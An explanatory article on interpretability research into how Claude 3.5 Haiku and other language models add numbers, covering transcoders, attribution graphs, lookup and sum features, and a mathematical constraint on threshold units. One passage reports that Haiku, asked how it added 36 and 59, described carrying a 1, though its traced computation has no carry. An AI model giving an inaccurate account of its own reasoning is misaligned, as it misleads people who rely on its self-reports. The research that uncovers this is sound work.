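# Lookup Features and General Sum Features in How Language Models Add

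## What do we need to know before looking inside a model that adds?

Large language models are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text, and many of them can also add. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, answers the prompt "36+59=" with 95, without writing out any steps. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out which internal computations produce a network's output. Its researchers often study sums like this one because anyone can check the answer and a computer can run every problem of a given size.

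Nobody gave the model a procedure for adding. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests two possible explanations for how it adds: it memorised a table of sums during training, or it follows a general method such as the column addition taught at school. Accuracy alone can't distinguish between them, because a complete table and a correct procedure would both get every answer right. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku does get every answer right when adding two numbers between 0 and 99, though there are only 10,000 such problems. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four other models and placed them "somewhere in the middle", with many memorised rules that each cover some of the problems and together produce the answer. To choose among these explanations, researchers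 have to look at the steps between prompt and answer.

### From "36+59=" to 95

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, splits "36+59=" into four tokens: 36, +, 59 and =. The model then converts each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it.

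A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, and the MLP processes each position separately. After the last layer, a final linear step turns the vector at the last position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. The running prompt ends in "=", so after the last layer the vector at "=" must contain what the model has computed about the sum, in a form that gives "95" the highest score.

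At the start, though, that vector contains nothing about 36 or 59. Attention has to bring the operands (the two numbers being added) over from their own positions, and several experiments suggest that the MLPs at "=" then combine them. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, compared operand changes that altered the answer with ones that left it the same, as replacing 36+59 with 40+55 would. The middle and late MLPs at the last position had a large effect on the output when the answer changed and a much smaller one when it did not, so they seem to carry information about the result. Attention had about the same effect in both cases, which is consistent with it only delivering the operands.

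A model can move the information it needs for addition to the last position in very few layers. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) removed connections from Llama 3 8B so that the last position could receive information from the other tokens in only two of the model's 32 layers. The reduced model still solved 85 per cent of the two-number additions that the full model gets right, and over 99 per cent of the three-number ones. It solved almost none of the word problems about cookies, so prompts of that sort must depend on the removed connections.

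Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, traced how the answer forms in another model, GPT-NeoX-20B. They applied the final scoring step to the residual stream at every layer, as if the model had stopped there. The operands appeared as top predictions after attention steps in the middle layers, and never after an MLP. The correct answer appeared from about layer 26 of 44 for sums below 100, and around layers 35 to 40 for larger sums. Each operand appeared in fewer than half of the prompts, and Baeumel and colleagues infer that the model often holds one of the two in a form that the scoring step does not reveal. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports the same role for attention in Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 2 9B.

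Most of this work uses numbers that fit in one token. Nikankin and colleagues kept operands and results between 0 and 1,000 for Llama 3 8B, and Baeumel and colleagues stopped at 520 because GPT-NeoX-20B has a token for every whole number up to 520. This restriction makes experiments much simpler, because the model produces the whole answer in one pass at one position, and an experimenter can change an operand by changing one token. It also narrows what the results cover, since Qwen and Gemma models split numbers into single digits. Mamidanna and colleagues call their dependence on one-token numbers the biggest limitation of their analysis. Column addition needs separate digits, so, as Nikankin and colleagues note, a model that receives digits one by one might well add differently.

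### Neurons, features and the cross-layer transcoder

If the combining happens in the MLPs, the natural thing to inspect is the neuron, the basic unit of an MLP. A neuron has an activation, a number that varies with the input, and a fixed output vector. The MLP multiplies each neuron's output vector by its activation and adds everything up:

MLP output = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + h₃v₃ + …

where h is an activation and v an output vector. For arithmetic, neurons are already fairly informative. In Llama 3 8B about 200 of them per layer, roughly 1.5 per cent, are enough for correct answers to a given operation, provided the rest of the circuit (the set of components that does the job) stays in place.

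Neurons are harder to interpret on text in general. Many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers suspect that one cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Polysemanticity makes it hard to tell whether a neuron used for addition also does addition in other texts. For example, a neuron that fires on sums ending in 5 and also in a table of star positions might be adding in both places, or it might be responding to two unrelated things.

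Researchers therefore train a second network to break the MLPs' activity into features, which are sparsely active and often interpretable units. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, a trained stand-in for all the MLPs of a model. Each of its features takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and computes a weighted sum of it. If the sum passes a threshold, the feature is active; otherwise its activation is exactly zero. An active feature then contributes to the imitated MLP output of its own layer and of every later layer:

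imitated MLP output at layer L = sum of (activation × output vector for layer L), over all features at layers up to L

Training brings the imitated outputs closer to the real ones and penalises feature activity, so few features are active at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and about 235 of them are active on an average token.

Models often repeat or amplify a signal over several layers. Because a cross-layer feature can contribute to many layers, it can represent all of these steps as one unit. Transcoder features also scored higher than neurons on two automated measures of interpretability, even after the researchers had zeroed the neurons' weaker activations. But transcoders are far from perfect imitations of the MLPs. For a smaller 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder led to the same next token as the real MLPs on only half of a set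 of test prompts that excluded the easiest cases.

### How researchers build an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows which features influence which other features and the output on one prompt. To make one for "36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues run the original model and replace its MLPs with the transcoder's features. They freeze attention by reusing the original model's pattern of which positions drew on which, and they also freeze the scaling factors that keep the vectors at a steady size. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP output, they add the difference back as an error node. These nodes make the substitute reproduce the original computation on this prompt exactly, but nobody can interpret what they contain.

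Freezing makes the remaining arithmetic simple. Apart from the features' own thresholds, everything between one feature and the next is now linear, so the influence of one on another is a plain product:

influence of feature s on feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

If a feature for "ends in 9" has activation 2 and its weight to a later feature is 0.5, it adds 1 to the later feature's input. A feature's total input is the sum of all such contributions, and the researchers can trace any activation back to its sources exactly.

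The full graph can have millions of connections. A pruning step removes the nodes and connections that matter least for the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. People then label the remaining features by hand and group those with similar roles, which produces a readable diagram of perhaps a dozen boxes. For 36+59, the boxes form parallel paths, some that compute the rough size of the total and one that computes its last digit.

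Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information reached "=" but not why attention fetched that information rather than something else. On a multiple-choice question, this left out how the model picked the right option, which was the interesting part. The omission matters less for addition if attention mostly just copies the operands to the last position, as the experiments on open models suggest.

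### How to read an operand plot

Researchers usually label a feature by collecting passages of text in which it is active and looking for what they have in common. Addition allows a more exact method, because researchers can test a feature on every problem in a range. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" and recorded how active each feature was on the "=" token. An operand plot shows one feature's activity as a 100-by-100 grid, with one operand along each side and one cell per problem. Nikankin and colleagues had drawn similar plots for neurons.

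| Pattern in the plot | What the unit responds to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One horizontal or vertical band | The size of one operand | A number near 59 |
| Horizontal or vertical stripes, ten apart | The last digit of one operand | A number ending in 9 |
| One diagonal band | The rough size of the total | A sum near 92 |
| Diagonal stripes, ten apart | The last digit of the total | A sum ending in 5 |
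| A regular grid of dots | The last digits of both operands | A number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 |
| A single patch | The rough sizes of both operands | A number near 36 plus one near 60 |

Cells with the same total lie on a diagonal because adding one to a and subtracting one from b leaves the sum unchanged. A feature for "_6 + _9", where the underscore stands for any digit, produces a grid of dots that is easy to confuse with diagonal stripes, since these sums all end in 5 and the dots therefore lie on the "ends in 5" diagonals. But the dots cover only part of those diagonals. The feature should be active in only 200 of the 10,000 cells, even if it accepts the operands in either order, whereas a feature for all sums ending in 5 should be active in 1,000, including 12+13 and 40+55.

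Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook a "_6 + _9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature because they had only looked at text examples, which were often followed by a number ending in 5. They corrected the mistake using the operand plot.

### Testing a graph by changing the model

A graph describes the substitute network, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it with interventions, in which they change an internal activation and observe what happens. Ablation removes a unit's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average. Patching replaces an activation with one recorded on a different prompt, such as "21+17=". Steering pushes an activation in a chosen direction.

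With transcoder features, Ameisen and colleagues often had to set activations to the negative of their original values, because zeroing them changed the output too little. They suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism. The design of these experiments also guarantees some of the predicted effects of one feature on the next, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output.

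### Narrow parts or general ones

With these tools, we can treat the choice between a table and a procedure as a question about whether the parts of the circuit are made for narrow cases or are general parts that the model uses in many places. A part can be narrow because it covers few sums, as "_6 + _9" does with its 200 cells, or because it works only in one sort of text, such as written sums with a plus sign. It can also be narrow in one way but not the other. A feature that covers a fiftieth of the grid might still be active wherever a text calls for adding a 6 and a 9, such as in a bank statement or a list of dates. An operand plot would not show this, because all 10,000 of its prompts are written sums.

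## How does Claude 3.5 Haiku compute 36 + 59?

In March 2025, Anthropic published an attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. In the graph, one path computes the last digit of the sum, while other parallel paths compute its approximate size. The paths meet only near the end, where 95 is the only number that fits both results.

Ameisen and colleagues made the graph from the prompt "calc: 36+59=". Haiku does not need the prefix "calc:", but the 18-layer research model they also studied adds much better with it, and they wanted to compare the two on the same prompt. The smaller model's graph has the same structure, but they present Haiku's because its patterns are clearer.

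### From the two operands to 95

At the operand tokens, the graph has separate features for each number's last digit, exact value and rough size. For 36 these are "ends in 6", "36" and "near 30", and for 59 they are "ends in 9", "59" and "near 59". Some respond to more than numerals. One "ends in 6" feature is also active on the word "six" and on "June", the sixth month.

Most of the remaining steps take place at the "=" token, after attention has brought the operands there. Add features become active first. For 59, they include "add _9", which responds to the last digit, and "add near 57", which responds to the approximate size. Each add feature responds to only one of the two numbers, so these two do not distinguish 36+59 from 12+59.

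Lookup features are the first to depend on both operands. For 36+59 they are the "_6 + _9" features, the "near 36 + near 60" features and a less precise "near 40 + near 50" group. They receive input from the add features and, through attention, directly from the operand tokens. Ameisen and colleagues argue that a model can't compute a general sum feature from separate operands in one step, and that lookup features are the intermediate step.

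Sum features then respond to the total itself. The "_6 + _9" features activate "sum ends in 5", and the rough lookup features activate "sum near 92". These two groups activate "sum ends in 95", and together they give the token "95" the highest score.

| Step | Last digit | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Operand features | ends in 6; ends in 9 | near 30; near 59 |
| Add features | add _9 | add near 57 |
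| Lookup features | _6 + _9 | near 36 + near 60; near 40 + near 50 |
| Sum features | sum ends in 5 | sum near 92 |

The numbers in the right-hand column are approximate, so 36 and 60 need not add up to 92. A label such as "near 92" gives roughly the centre of the range in which a feature is active, and that range includes 95, the correct total.

The steps are also less strictly ordered than they appear in the table, because features can influence the output without going through every later step. The "_6 + _9" features directly raise the scores of number tokens that end in 5, and the rough-size features do the same for numbers in their range. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers. Before that, the model has several partial answers, each of which rules out many numbers.

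### Two ways to sort the features

These labels come from *Circuit Tracing*, which examines features across all 10,000 problems with operands from 0 to 99 and classifies each feature by its computational role and the condition that makes it active.

The three main feature roles differ in how activation depends on the operands a and b. An add feature activates when one operand meets a condition; depending on the feature, that operand may be a, b, or either. A lookup feature activates when a meets one condition *and* b meets another. A sum feature activates when a+b meets a condition. Two other groups matter less for computing a particular answer. "Mostly active" features are active at "=" on most of the 10,000 prompts, so they carry little information about the operands. "Miscellaneous" features have mixed patterns in their operand plots and less influence on the output.

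The conditions vary in precision. Some pick out one digit or one exact number, some cover an exact range of, say, 2 or 10 numbers, and others cover a fuzzy range 2 to 50 wide. Some features respond to a number's actual size, and others only to its remainder after division. A feature that works modulo 10 responds to the remainder after division by 10, which is the last digit. "Sum ends in 95" works modulo 100, so it should be active for totals of both 95 and 195. Conditions modulo 2, 5, 25 and 50 also occur, but less often.

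A few features, such as "starts with 51", depend on how a number is written. Numbers that start with 9 include 9, 95 and 950, which differ in both size and last digit, so a feature for them represents neither property. Ameisen and colleagues found that such features have little influence on addition, though they may matter more for other tasks with numbers.

A feature's role and condition can vary independently. For example, "_6 + _9" and "near 36 + near 60" have the same role but very different precision. "add _9" and "_6 + _9" both use last digits but have different roles. The researchers say they struggled to distinguish rough-size features of different widths from text examples alone.

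### Adding without a carry

Neither the last digit nor the rough size is enough to determine the sum. Many numbers end in 5, including 85, 95 and 105, and about ten numbers lie between 90 and 100, but only 95 meets both conditions.

This works for any sum because ten consecutive whole numbers contain each last digit exactly once, so the size paths only have to narrow the total down to a range of ten. If they narrowed it to a range of twenty, such as 83 to 102, a last digit of 5 would fit both 85 and 95.

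The features' contributions to each token's score add up, so the model doesn't need a separate step to compare the two lists of candidates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the "sum ends in 5" features add 4 to the score of every number ending in 5, and the "sum near 92" features add 4 to the score of every number from 88 to 97. The score of 95 then rises by 8, while those of 85, 92 and 105 rise by only 4. In the real model the ranges are fuzzy, and some of the combining happens earlier, when both kinds of information feed into the "sum ends in 95" features.

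The usual school method handles 36+59 differently. It adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and then adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. It can't finish the tens until it has added the units. In 32+53, the tens digits are also 3 and 5 and the total also ends in 5, but the total is 85 instead of 95 because there is no 1 to carry.

Haiku's graph has no feature for a carried 1. None is needed, because the size features respond to how large each whole number is, so the estimate already reflects the 6 in 36 and the 9 in 59. The estimate is near 92 for 36+59, whereas it would be near 85 for 32+53, which has the same tens digits. The last digit is then used to correct the small remaining error. The estimate and the last digit can be computed in parallel, but if the estimate were off by more than five, the nearest number with the right last digit would be the wrong sum.

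The model seems to use both a memorised table and a method, but the table is much smaller than a full list of answers would be. If order does not matter, there are 5,050 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, but only 55 pairs of last digits. Lindsey and colleagues compare this table to the one-digit addition table that many people know by heart. The accompanying estimate is less like what schools teach.

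Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the sum in a conversation, then asked how it got the answer. It described the school method, including the carried 1. They traced the "95" in this longer prompt and found the same operand, add, lookup and sum features as before. The reply was right that 6 and 9 mattered as a pair, but the graph contains no carry and no separate addition of the tens digits. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a different process. This single exchange shows that such a mismatch can happen, but not how often.

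### Suppressing parts of the calculation

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the original model works as the graph suggests by suppressing one group of features at a time and recording the effect on later features and on the answer. They write that they set each group's activation to the negative of its original value, but a figure caption in *Circuit Tracing* gives a factor of −2, so the strength may have differed between experiments.

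The researchers first run the model normally and record the output of every MLP. They then run it again and, up to a chosen layer, use the recorded outputs with the altered features' contributions added in. After that layer the model runs on its own, except that attention patterns stay as they were in the normal run. This procedure avoids counting a feature's effect twice, but because the attention patterns are fixed, the intervention can't change where the model attends.

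Suppressing either "ends in 6" or "ends in 9" weakened the whole last-digit path, including "_6 + _9", "sum ends in 5" and "sum ends in 95", but left the size path, including "sum near 92", mostly intact. Suppressing the size features "near 30" and "near 59" weakened the rough lookup features and "sum near 92", while the last-digit path stayed as it was. Disturbing either path therefore has little effect on the other, which is good evidence that the two are separate.

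The answer changed partly as expected. The model answered 98 with "ends in 6" suppressed and 91 with "ends in 9" suppressed. In both cases only the last digit changed, as it should if the size path still worked.

The specific last digits are harder to explain. A model that has lost the last digit but kept the rough size should spread its probability over several numbers in the nineties, yet Haiku gave 98 with confidence. Ameisen and colleagues point out that 9+9 ends in 8, as if the model had added the remaining 9 to itself. By that logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should leave 6+6 and produce 92, but the answer was 91. They advise against taking this sort of numerology too seriously. Pushing a feature below zero may also do more than remove it, since it puts the model into a state that ordinary text might never produce.

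Suppressing the "_6 + _9" lookup features made the model spread its prediction over a range of about 5 numbers instead of concentrating it on 95. This fits the graph well, because without the digit pair the model should have only an estimate. The range is also about half the ten numbers that the method allows.

However, suppressing "sum ends in 95" spread the prediction over a wider band. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that this band comes from the "sum near 92" features. If so, it is unclear why the estimate looked sharper when they suppressed the lookup features instead. The two interventions may have disturbed different amounts of the rest of the circuit, or the simplified graph may leave out another source of information about the exact total.

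The evidence is stronger for the last-digit path than for the size path. The main plot of output changes covers only "ends in 6", "ends in 9", "_6 + _9" and "sum ends in 95", so support for the size path comes mainly from changes in other features, and the procedure guarantees some of those changes. A more direct test would be to replace the size features with those from 32+53. If the graph is right, the answer should fall from 95 to 85, keeping its last digit. Ameisen and colleagues don't describe making this replacement for 36 + 59.

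The researchers also acknowledge that their validation is coarse. They usually alter a whole group of features at once, try several layers for the intervention, and report the layer with the largest effect. All of these results are for one sum, 36 + 59, and the same features could in principle play different roles in another, such as 47 + 18.

### Connections across 10,000 sums

To find out whether the circuit for 36+59 is part of something more general, Ameisen and colleagues looked at the connections between features without running any particular prompt. They used virtual weights. A virtual weight measures how strongly one feature pushes another up or down through the residual stream:

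virtual weight from s to t = (sum of s's output vectors for the layers between s and t) · (input weights of t)

The dot means we multiply matching entries of the two vectors and add the results. If the summed output vector were (2, 0, 1) and the input weights (1, 3, −1), the virtual weight would be 2 + 0 − 1 = 1. This weight is the same for every prompt, even though the activation of s varies.

Virtual weights leave out influence that passes through attention, because that influence depends on where the model attends in a given text. They also leave out influence that passes through a third feature. These omissions are tolerable for addition because most of the calculation happens at "=", and features at the same position can affect one another directly.

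Interference is a bigger problem. Millions of features share the residual stream, so nearly every pair has some virtual weight, even though the weight has no effect if the two features are never active together. In the 18-layer model, some of the largest weights of a feature that promotes names of games connect it to features for peptides, oil refining and car design. Ameisen and colleagues avoided most of this noise by keeping only features that are active on at least 10 of the 10,000 addition prompts.

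Among the features that remained, most connections made sense given the two features' operand plots. The ones around 36+59 in Haiku show how widely the model shares the parts of this calculation:

- The "add _9" features feed "_6 + _9", but also "_9 + _9", "_0 + _9" and other lookup features that involve a 9.
- The "_6 + _9" features feed "sum ends in 95", but also "sum ends in 15", "sum ends in 25" and others of the same kind.
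- The "sum ends in 5" features receive input from "_6 + _9", but also from other pairs such as "_8 + _7" and "_4 + _1".
- The "near 36 + near 60" features receive input from "add near 62" as well as from "add near 57".

The "_6 + _9" features should therefore contribute to 16+29 and 76+9 in the same way as to 36+59, with other size features determining the tens digit. Ameisen and colleagues think a feature such as "sum ends in 25" likely needs support from size features to become active, which would explain why it is inactive on 36+59 even though "_6 + _9" promotes it.

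Five pairs of last digits give a sum ending in 5: 0 and 5, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 6 and 9, and 7 and 8. Each lookup feature covers only one of these pairs, so the sum feature needs input from all five lookup features to respond to every sum that ends in 5.

The connection from "add _9" to "_9 + _9" may also explain the answer 98. When "ends in 6" was pushed below zero, "_9 + _9" might have become active in place of "_6 + _9". Nobody has shown this, and it would not explain the answer 91.

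The smaller, 18-layer model has a similar network. Ameisen and colleagues published an interactive map of 2,931 features that are prominent when this model adds numbers of up to two digits. It has the same families of features as Haiku, but they are less precise. It answers 98.6 per cent of the 10,000 problems correctly and makes about 140 mistakes, while Haiku makes none. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the imprecision could cause these mistakes. That would fit the method, since an imprecise estimate of the total can leave two candidates with the same last digit.

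## Why would a model need lookup features before it can have sum features?

In Haiku's circuit, the add features activate lookup features such as "_6 + _9", which then activate sum features such as "sum ends in 5". Ameisen and colleagues explain the intermediate step with a short mathematical argument they call the parallelogram constraint. It applies to any unit that adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold, as a transcoder feature does.

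### What a single threshold can't do

Suppose a unit at "=" receives a constant c, one contribution from the first operand and one from the second. Its total input for the sum x + y is

p(x, y) = c + f(x) + g(y)

and the unit is active when p is above its threshold. The functions f and g can take any shape. For example, f could be large for every number ending in 6, and g could be large only for numbers near 60.

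Now take a second sum, z + w, and swap the second operands of the two sums. The total input stays the same, because both sides contain the same four contributions and two constants:

p(x, y) + p(z, w) = p(x, w) + p(z, y)

With 1+4 and 2+3, this becomes p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4). If the threshold is 1.5 and the unit is active on both 1+4 and 2+3, the left side is more than 3. At least one term on the right must then be more than 1.5, so the unit is also active on 1+3 or 2+4. Those sums are 4 and 6, so the unit can't be a clean "sum is 5" feature.

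On an operand plot, the four problems are the corners of a rectangle, and a unit active at two opposite corners must also be active at one or both of the others. Stripes across one operand, grids of dots and single patches all satisfy this rule, so a unit can produce them in one step. A diagonal band breaks the rule, because a "sum near 92" unit active on both 36+59 and 59+36 would also have to be active on 36+36 (72) or 59+59 (118), neither of which is near 92.

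Of the 100 ordered pairs of last digits, ten have a sum ending in 5. A one-step "sum ends in 5" unit that activates on all ten must also activate on at least 45 of the 90 wrong pairs. In a grid of all 100 pairs, any two correct pairs are opposite corners of a rectangle whose other two corners are wrong pairs, and at least one of those wrong pairs must activate the unit. The ten correct pairs form 45 such rectangles, and no two rectangles share a wrong corner, so each rectangle adds at least one different wrong pair.

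If we don't allow any wrong pairs, the unit can cover only one of the ten correct pairs, which makes it a lookup feature for one order of the operands. For last digits, then, a lookup feature is the largest part of a sum feature that a single threshold can produce without errors.

### Building a sum feature in two steps

For example, suppose a unit has a threshold of 1.5 and a weight of 1 from each of two features, "first number ends in 6" and "second number ends in 9". Its input is 2 for 36+59, 1 for 36+52 or 12+59, and 0 for 12+52. Only the first input is above the threshold, so the unit is active only when both conditions hold.

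We can build nine more units in the same way, for 0+5, 1+4, 2+3, 3+2, 4+1, 5+0, 7+8, 8+7 and 9+6. A later unit with a weight of 1 from each of the ten and a threshold of 0.5 is active whenever one of them is. It is active on 1+4 and 2+3 but not on 1+3 or 2+4. This doesn't contradict the constraint, because each lookup unit's contribution to the later unit depends on both operands at once, rather than on just one.

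This method takes 100 lookup units, ten for each of the ten possible endings. If every unit accepted its two digits in either order, 55 would be enough, with ten for doubles such as 6+6 and 45 for pairs of different digits. Each odd ending would then need five units and each even ending six, because two doubles produce each even ending (1+1 and 6+6 both end in 2).

The constraint makes some intermediate step necessary, but that step doesn't have to be a lookup table. A unit can detect whether a total is at least a certain size in one step, because a + b just adds one contribution from each operand. For example, one unit could switch on when the total reaches 88, and another when it reaches 98. A later unit that adds the first and subtracts the second would be active only for totals from 88 to 97, which makes it a "sum near 92" feature built without lookup features.

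The same trick works for last digits. Two last digits add up to something between 0 and 18, and the full sum ends in 5 exactly when they add up to 5 or 15. Four units that switch on at 5, 6, 15 and 16 can detect this, and 18 units, one for each threshold from 1 to 18, are enough for all ten endings, compared with 55 for the smaller lookup table. So we can't conclude from mathematics alone that a model will use lookup features. The evidence that Haiku uses them is that they appear in its graph and that suppressing them changes its answer. The transcoder may also favour lookup features, since its training penalises activity and most of the 18 threshold units would be active on many more sums than a lookup feature.

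### A lookup feature that accepts both orders

The toy unit for "_6 + _9" is active on 36+59 but not on 59+36. Anthropic's researchers describe the feature in Haiku as responding to a 6 and a 9 in either order, which creates a puzzle. The constraint applies to lookup features as well, and for these two sums it gives

p(6, 9) + p(9, 6) = p(6, 6) + p(9, 9)

A feature that is active on both 6+9 and 9+6 should therefore also be active on 6+6 or 9+9. If it responds equally to the two orders, the inputs for 6+6 and 9+9 must average to the input for 6+9, so at least one of them must be at least as large. For example, suppose 6 has a weight of 1.2 in either position, 9 has a weight of 0.8, and the threshold is 1.8. The input is 2 for 6+9, 1.6 for 9+9 and 2.4 for 6+6, so the feature is inactive on 9+9 but even more active on 6+6 than on 6+9.

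This would be easy to see on an operand plot. Besides the dots where one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, there would be dots where both end in 6 or both end in 9, and some of these would be at least as strong as the 6-and-9 dots. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the constraint only with a general sum feature and don't apply it to this one.

If the extra dots are there, the label "_6 + _9" is incomplete. The feature would also raise the scores of numbers ending in 5 on sums such as 36+46, whose answer ends in 2, and other features would have to correct for this. If the dots are missing, the feature's input must contain something that depends on both operands. Two separate features under one label, one for each order, would avoid the problem, but the researchers describe a single feature that responds to both orders.

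### What could relax the constraint

The most obvious way around the constraint is for an earlier layer to combine the operands first. A feature reads from the residual stream, which contains the output of every earlier MLP. A two-way "_6 + _9" feature could therefore receive input from two earlier one-way units, just as the later unit in the toy example receives input from ten. The combining could even start before "=", because the vector at 59 can already contain information about 36. So the constraint strictly applies only to the first units that combine the two operands.

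Normalisation, the rescaling that keeps vectors at a steady size, can also break the equation, because the scaling factor depends on the whole vector and therefore on both operands. Suppose "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and each operand adds its direction to the vector at "=". The vector then has length 2 for 6+6 and √2 for 6+9. Without normalisation, a unit that reads both directions with a weight of 1 would get an input of 2 in both cases. After division by the vector's length, it gets 1 for 6+6 and 9+9, and about 1.41 for 6+9 and 9+6. With a threshold of 1.2, it is a two-way lookup unit with no extra dots.

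In a real model, the vector contains a lot of other information, which makes this effect smaller. If the rest of the vector has length 3 and is perpendicular to both directions, the two inputs become 0.55 and 0.60. A threshold could still separate them, but with little room for noise.

Attention can have a similar effect. Each attention head divides a fixed total of attention among the earlier positions. If the share that goes to the first operand depends on the second operand, so does the first operand's contribution. In an attribution graph, the researchers freeze attention and the scaling factors, but only for a single prompt. The constraint involves four prompts, whose attention patterns and scaling factors can all differ. It holds only if these differences are small, as they might be if attention does little more than copy the operands.

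Finally, the MLP itself may multiply two inputs. The constraint covers neurons that apply a nonlinear function to the sum of their inputs, which is how Ameisen and colleagues describe them. But many recent models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron takes two weighted sums of the same vector, a "gate" reading and an "up" reading, applies a nonlinear function to the gate reading, and multiplies the result by the up reading. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) reports that gated MLPs outperform standard MLPs with the same number of parameters.

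To see what multiplication adds, leave out the nonlinear function and write the vector at "=" as a + b, with one part from each operand. The neuron's activation is then

(gate·a + gate·b) × (up·a + up·b)

When we multiply this out, two of the four terms each depend on a single operand, but (gate·a)(up·b) and (gate·b)(up·a) depend on both. The constraint holds only if these two terms are missing. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023) shows that all the nonlinearity in a bilinear layer consists of interactions like these between pairs of inputs.

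Multiplication also makes some sum features possible in one step. If the gate reading is 1 when the first operand is even and −1 when it is odd, and the up reading does the same for the second operand, the product is 1 for every even total and −1 for every odd one. A unit can also detect "_6 + _9" in either order if the gate reading is positive when the first number ends in 6 and negative when it ends in 9, and the up reading is positive when the second number ends in 9 and negative when it ends in 6. The table compares this unit with an additive one that has equal weights for 6 and 9. The gated columns include SiLU, the nonlinear function in Llama 3.1 8B, which leaves large positive readings almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones almost to zero.

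| Last digits | Additive unit | Gated neuron, readings of ±1 | Gated neuron, readings of ±5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 9 | 2 | 0.73 | 24.8 |
| 9 + 6 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 6 + 6 | 2 | −0.73 | −24.8 |
| 9 + 9 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.17 |

With small readings, the gated neuron is positive for both orders and negative for both doubles, which no additive unit can achieve. With large readings, its response to 9+6 nearly disappears, and its positive side is again a one-way lookup unit. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) make the general point in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that, at high activations, each sign of a gated neuron's output responds to roughly one direction in its input. A neuron that responds to one direction is close to an additive unit, so gating may relax the constraint less than the formula suggests.

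Real models seem to use the multiplication to some extent. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that read one quantity through the gate and the other through the up reading when the model adds months or hours. However, gating can't explain a two-way feature in a transcoder, because the transcoder's own features only add up their inputs and apply a threshold, whatever kind of MLP the original model has. A two-way feature without extra dots would have to depend on earlier layers, normalisation or attention.

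### Three senses of "general"

People can mean at least three things when they call a feature general: that many pairs of operands activate it, that it is active in many kinds of text, or that many later computations use it. So it is ambiguous to call lookup features the narrow, memorised part of the circuit and sum features the general part.

The parallelogram constraint concerns only the first of these senses. It limits how many operand pairs a unit can cover without errors, and it implies nothing about where else the unit is active or what its output feeds into. Even in this first sense, sum features aren't always more general. A two-way "_6 + _9" feature covers 200 cells of an operand plot, but a "sum ends in 95" feature covers only 100, because each first operand has exactly one partner that gives that ending.

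The connections between features show generality in the third sense. The "_6 + _9" features feed several sum features besides "sum ends in 95", so the model uses them in many different sums. People likewise memorise the single fact 6+9=15 and use it in long column additions, bills and dates. A feature can also be general in the first sense and narrow in the second. For example, a feature that detected every even total, but only after a plus sign and an equals sign, would cover half the operand plot but would not work in a bank statement.

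The second sense is the hardest to measure, because the result depends on how finely the transcoder divides the model's activity. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and features seemed to become more specific as the transcoder grew. A larger transcoder might therefore split "_6 + _9" into one feature for written sums and others for different kinds of text, even if the model does the same calculation in every case.

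## Are these features used where no sum is written?

At least one "_6 + _9" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku is also active where no sum is written. Lindsey and colleagues noticed this while reading passages from public datasets that activate it. Many of the passages were not arithmetic problems, but often adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 gave a reason to expect a number ending in 5 next. They give three examples: a table of astronomical times, a table of business costs and a journal citation. They traced and tested only the citation.

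### A printed 6 and an unprinted 9

The astronomical table, a scan full of misread characters, lists when each measurement period began and ended, but not how long it lasted. In the last row, the period begins at minute 6 and ends at minute 45, and the feature is most active just before the 45. The previous periods lasted 38 to 39 minutes, so anyone who compared their start and end times would expect the last one to end close to minute 45.

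The second table shows a company's customers, revenue and costs by month. In the cost column, $35,820 follows $26,880, and the feature is active just before $35,820. Lindsey and colleagues describe the column as rising by $8,970, although the last two increases are each $8,940. Either increase is about 9 thousand and takes the cost from 26 thousand to 35 thousand, which is presumably where the 6, the 9 and the 5 come from.

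The citation "Polymer, 36, 837, 1995" gives a journal's name, the volume, the page and the year. The first volume of *Polymer* appeared in 1960, so the year of any volume is its number plus 1959. For volume 36 this gives 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the last digits of the two numbers being added are 9 and 6.

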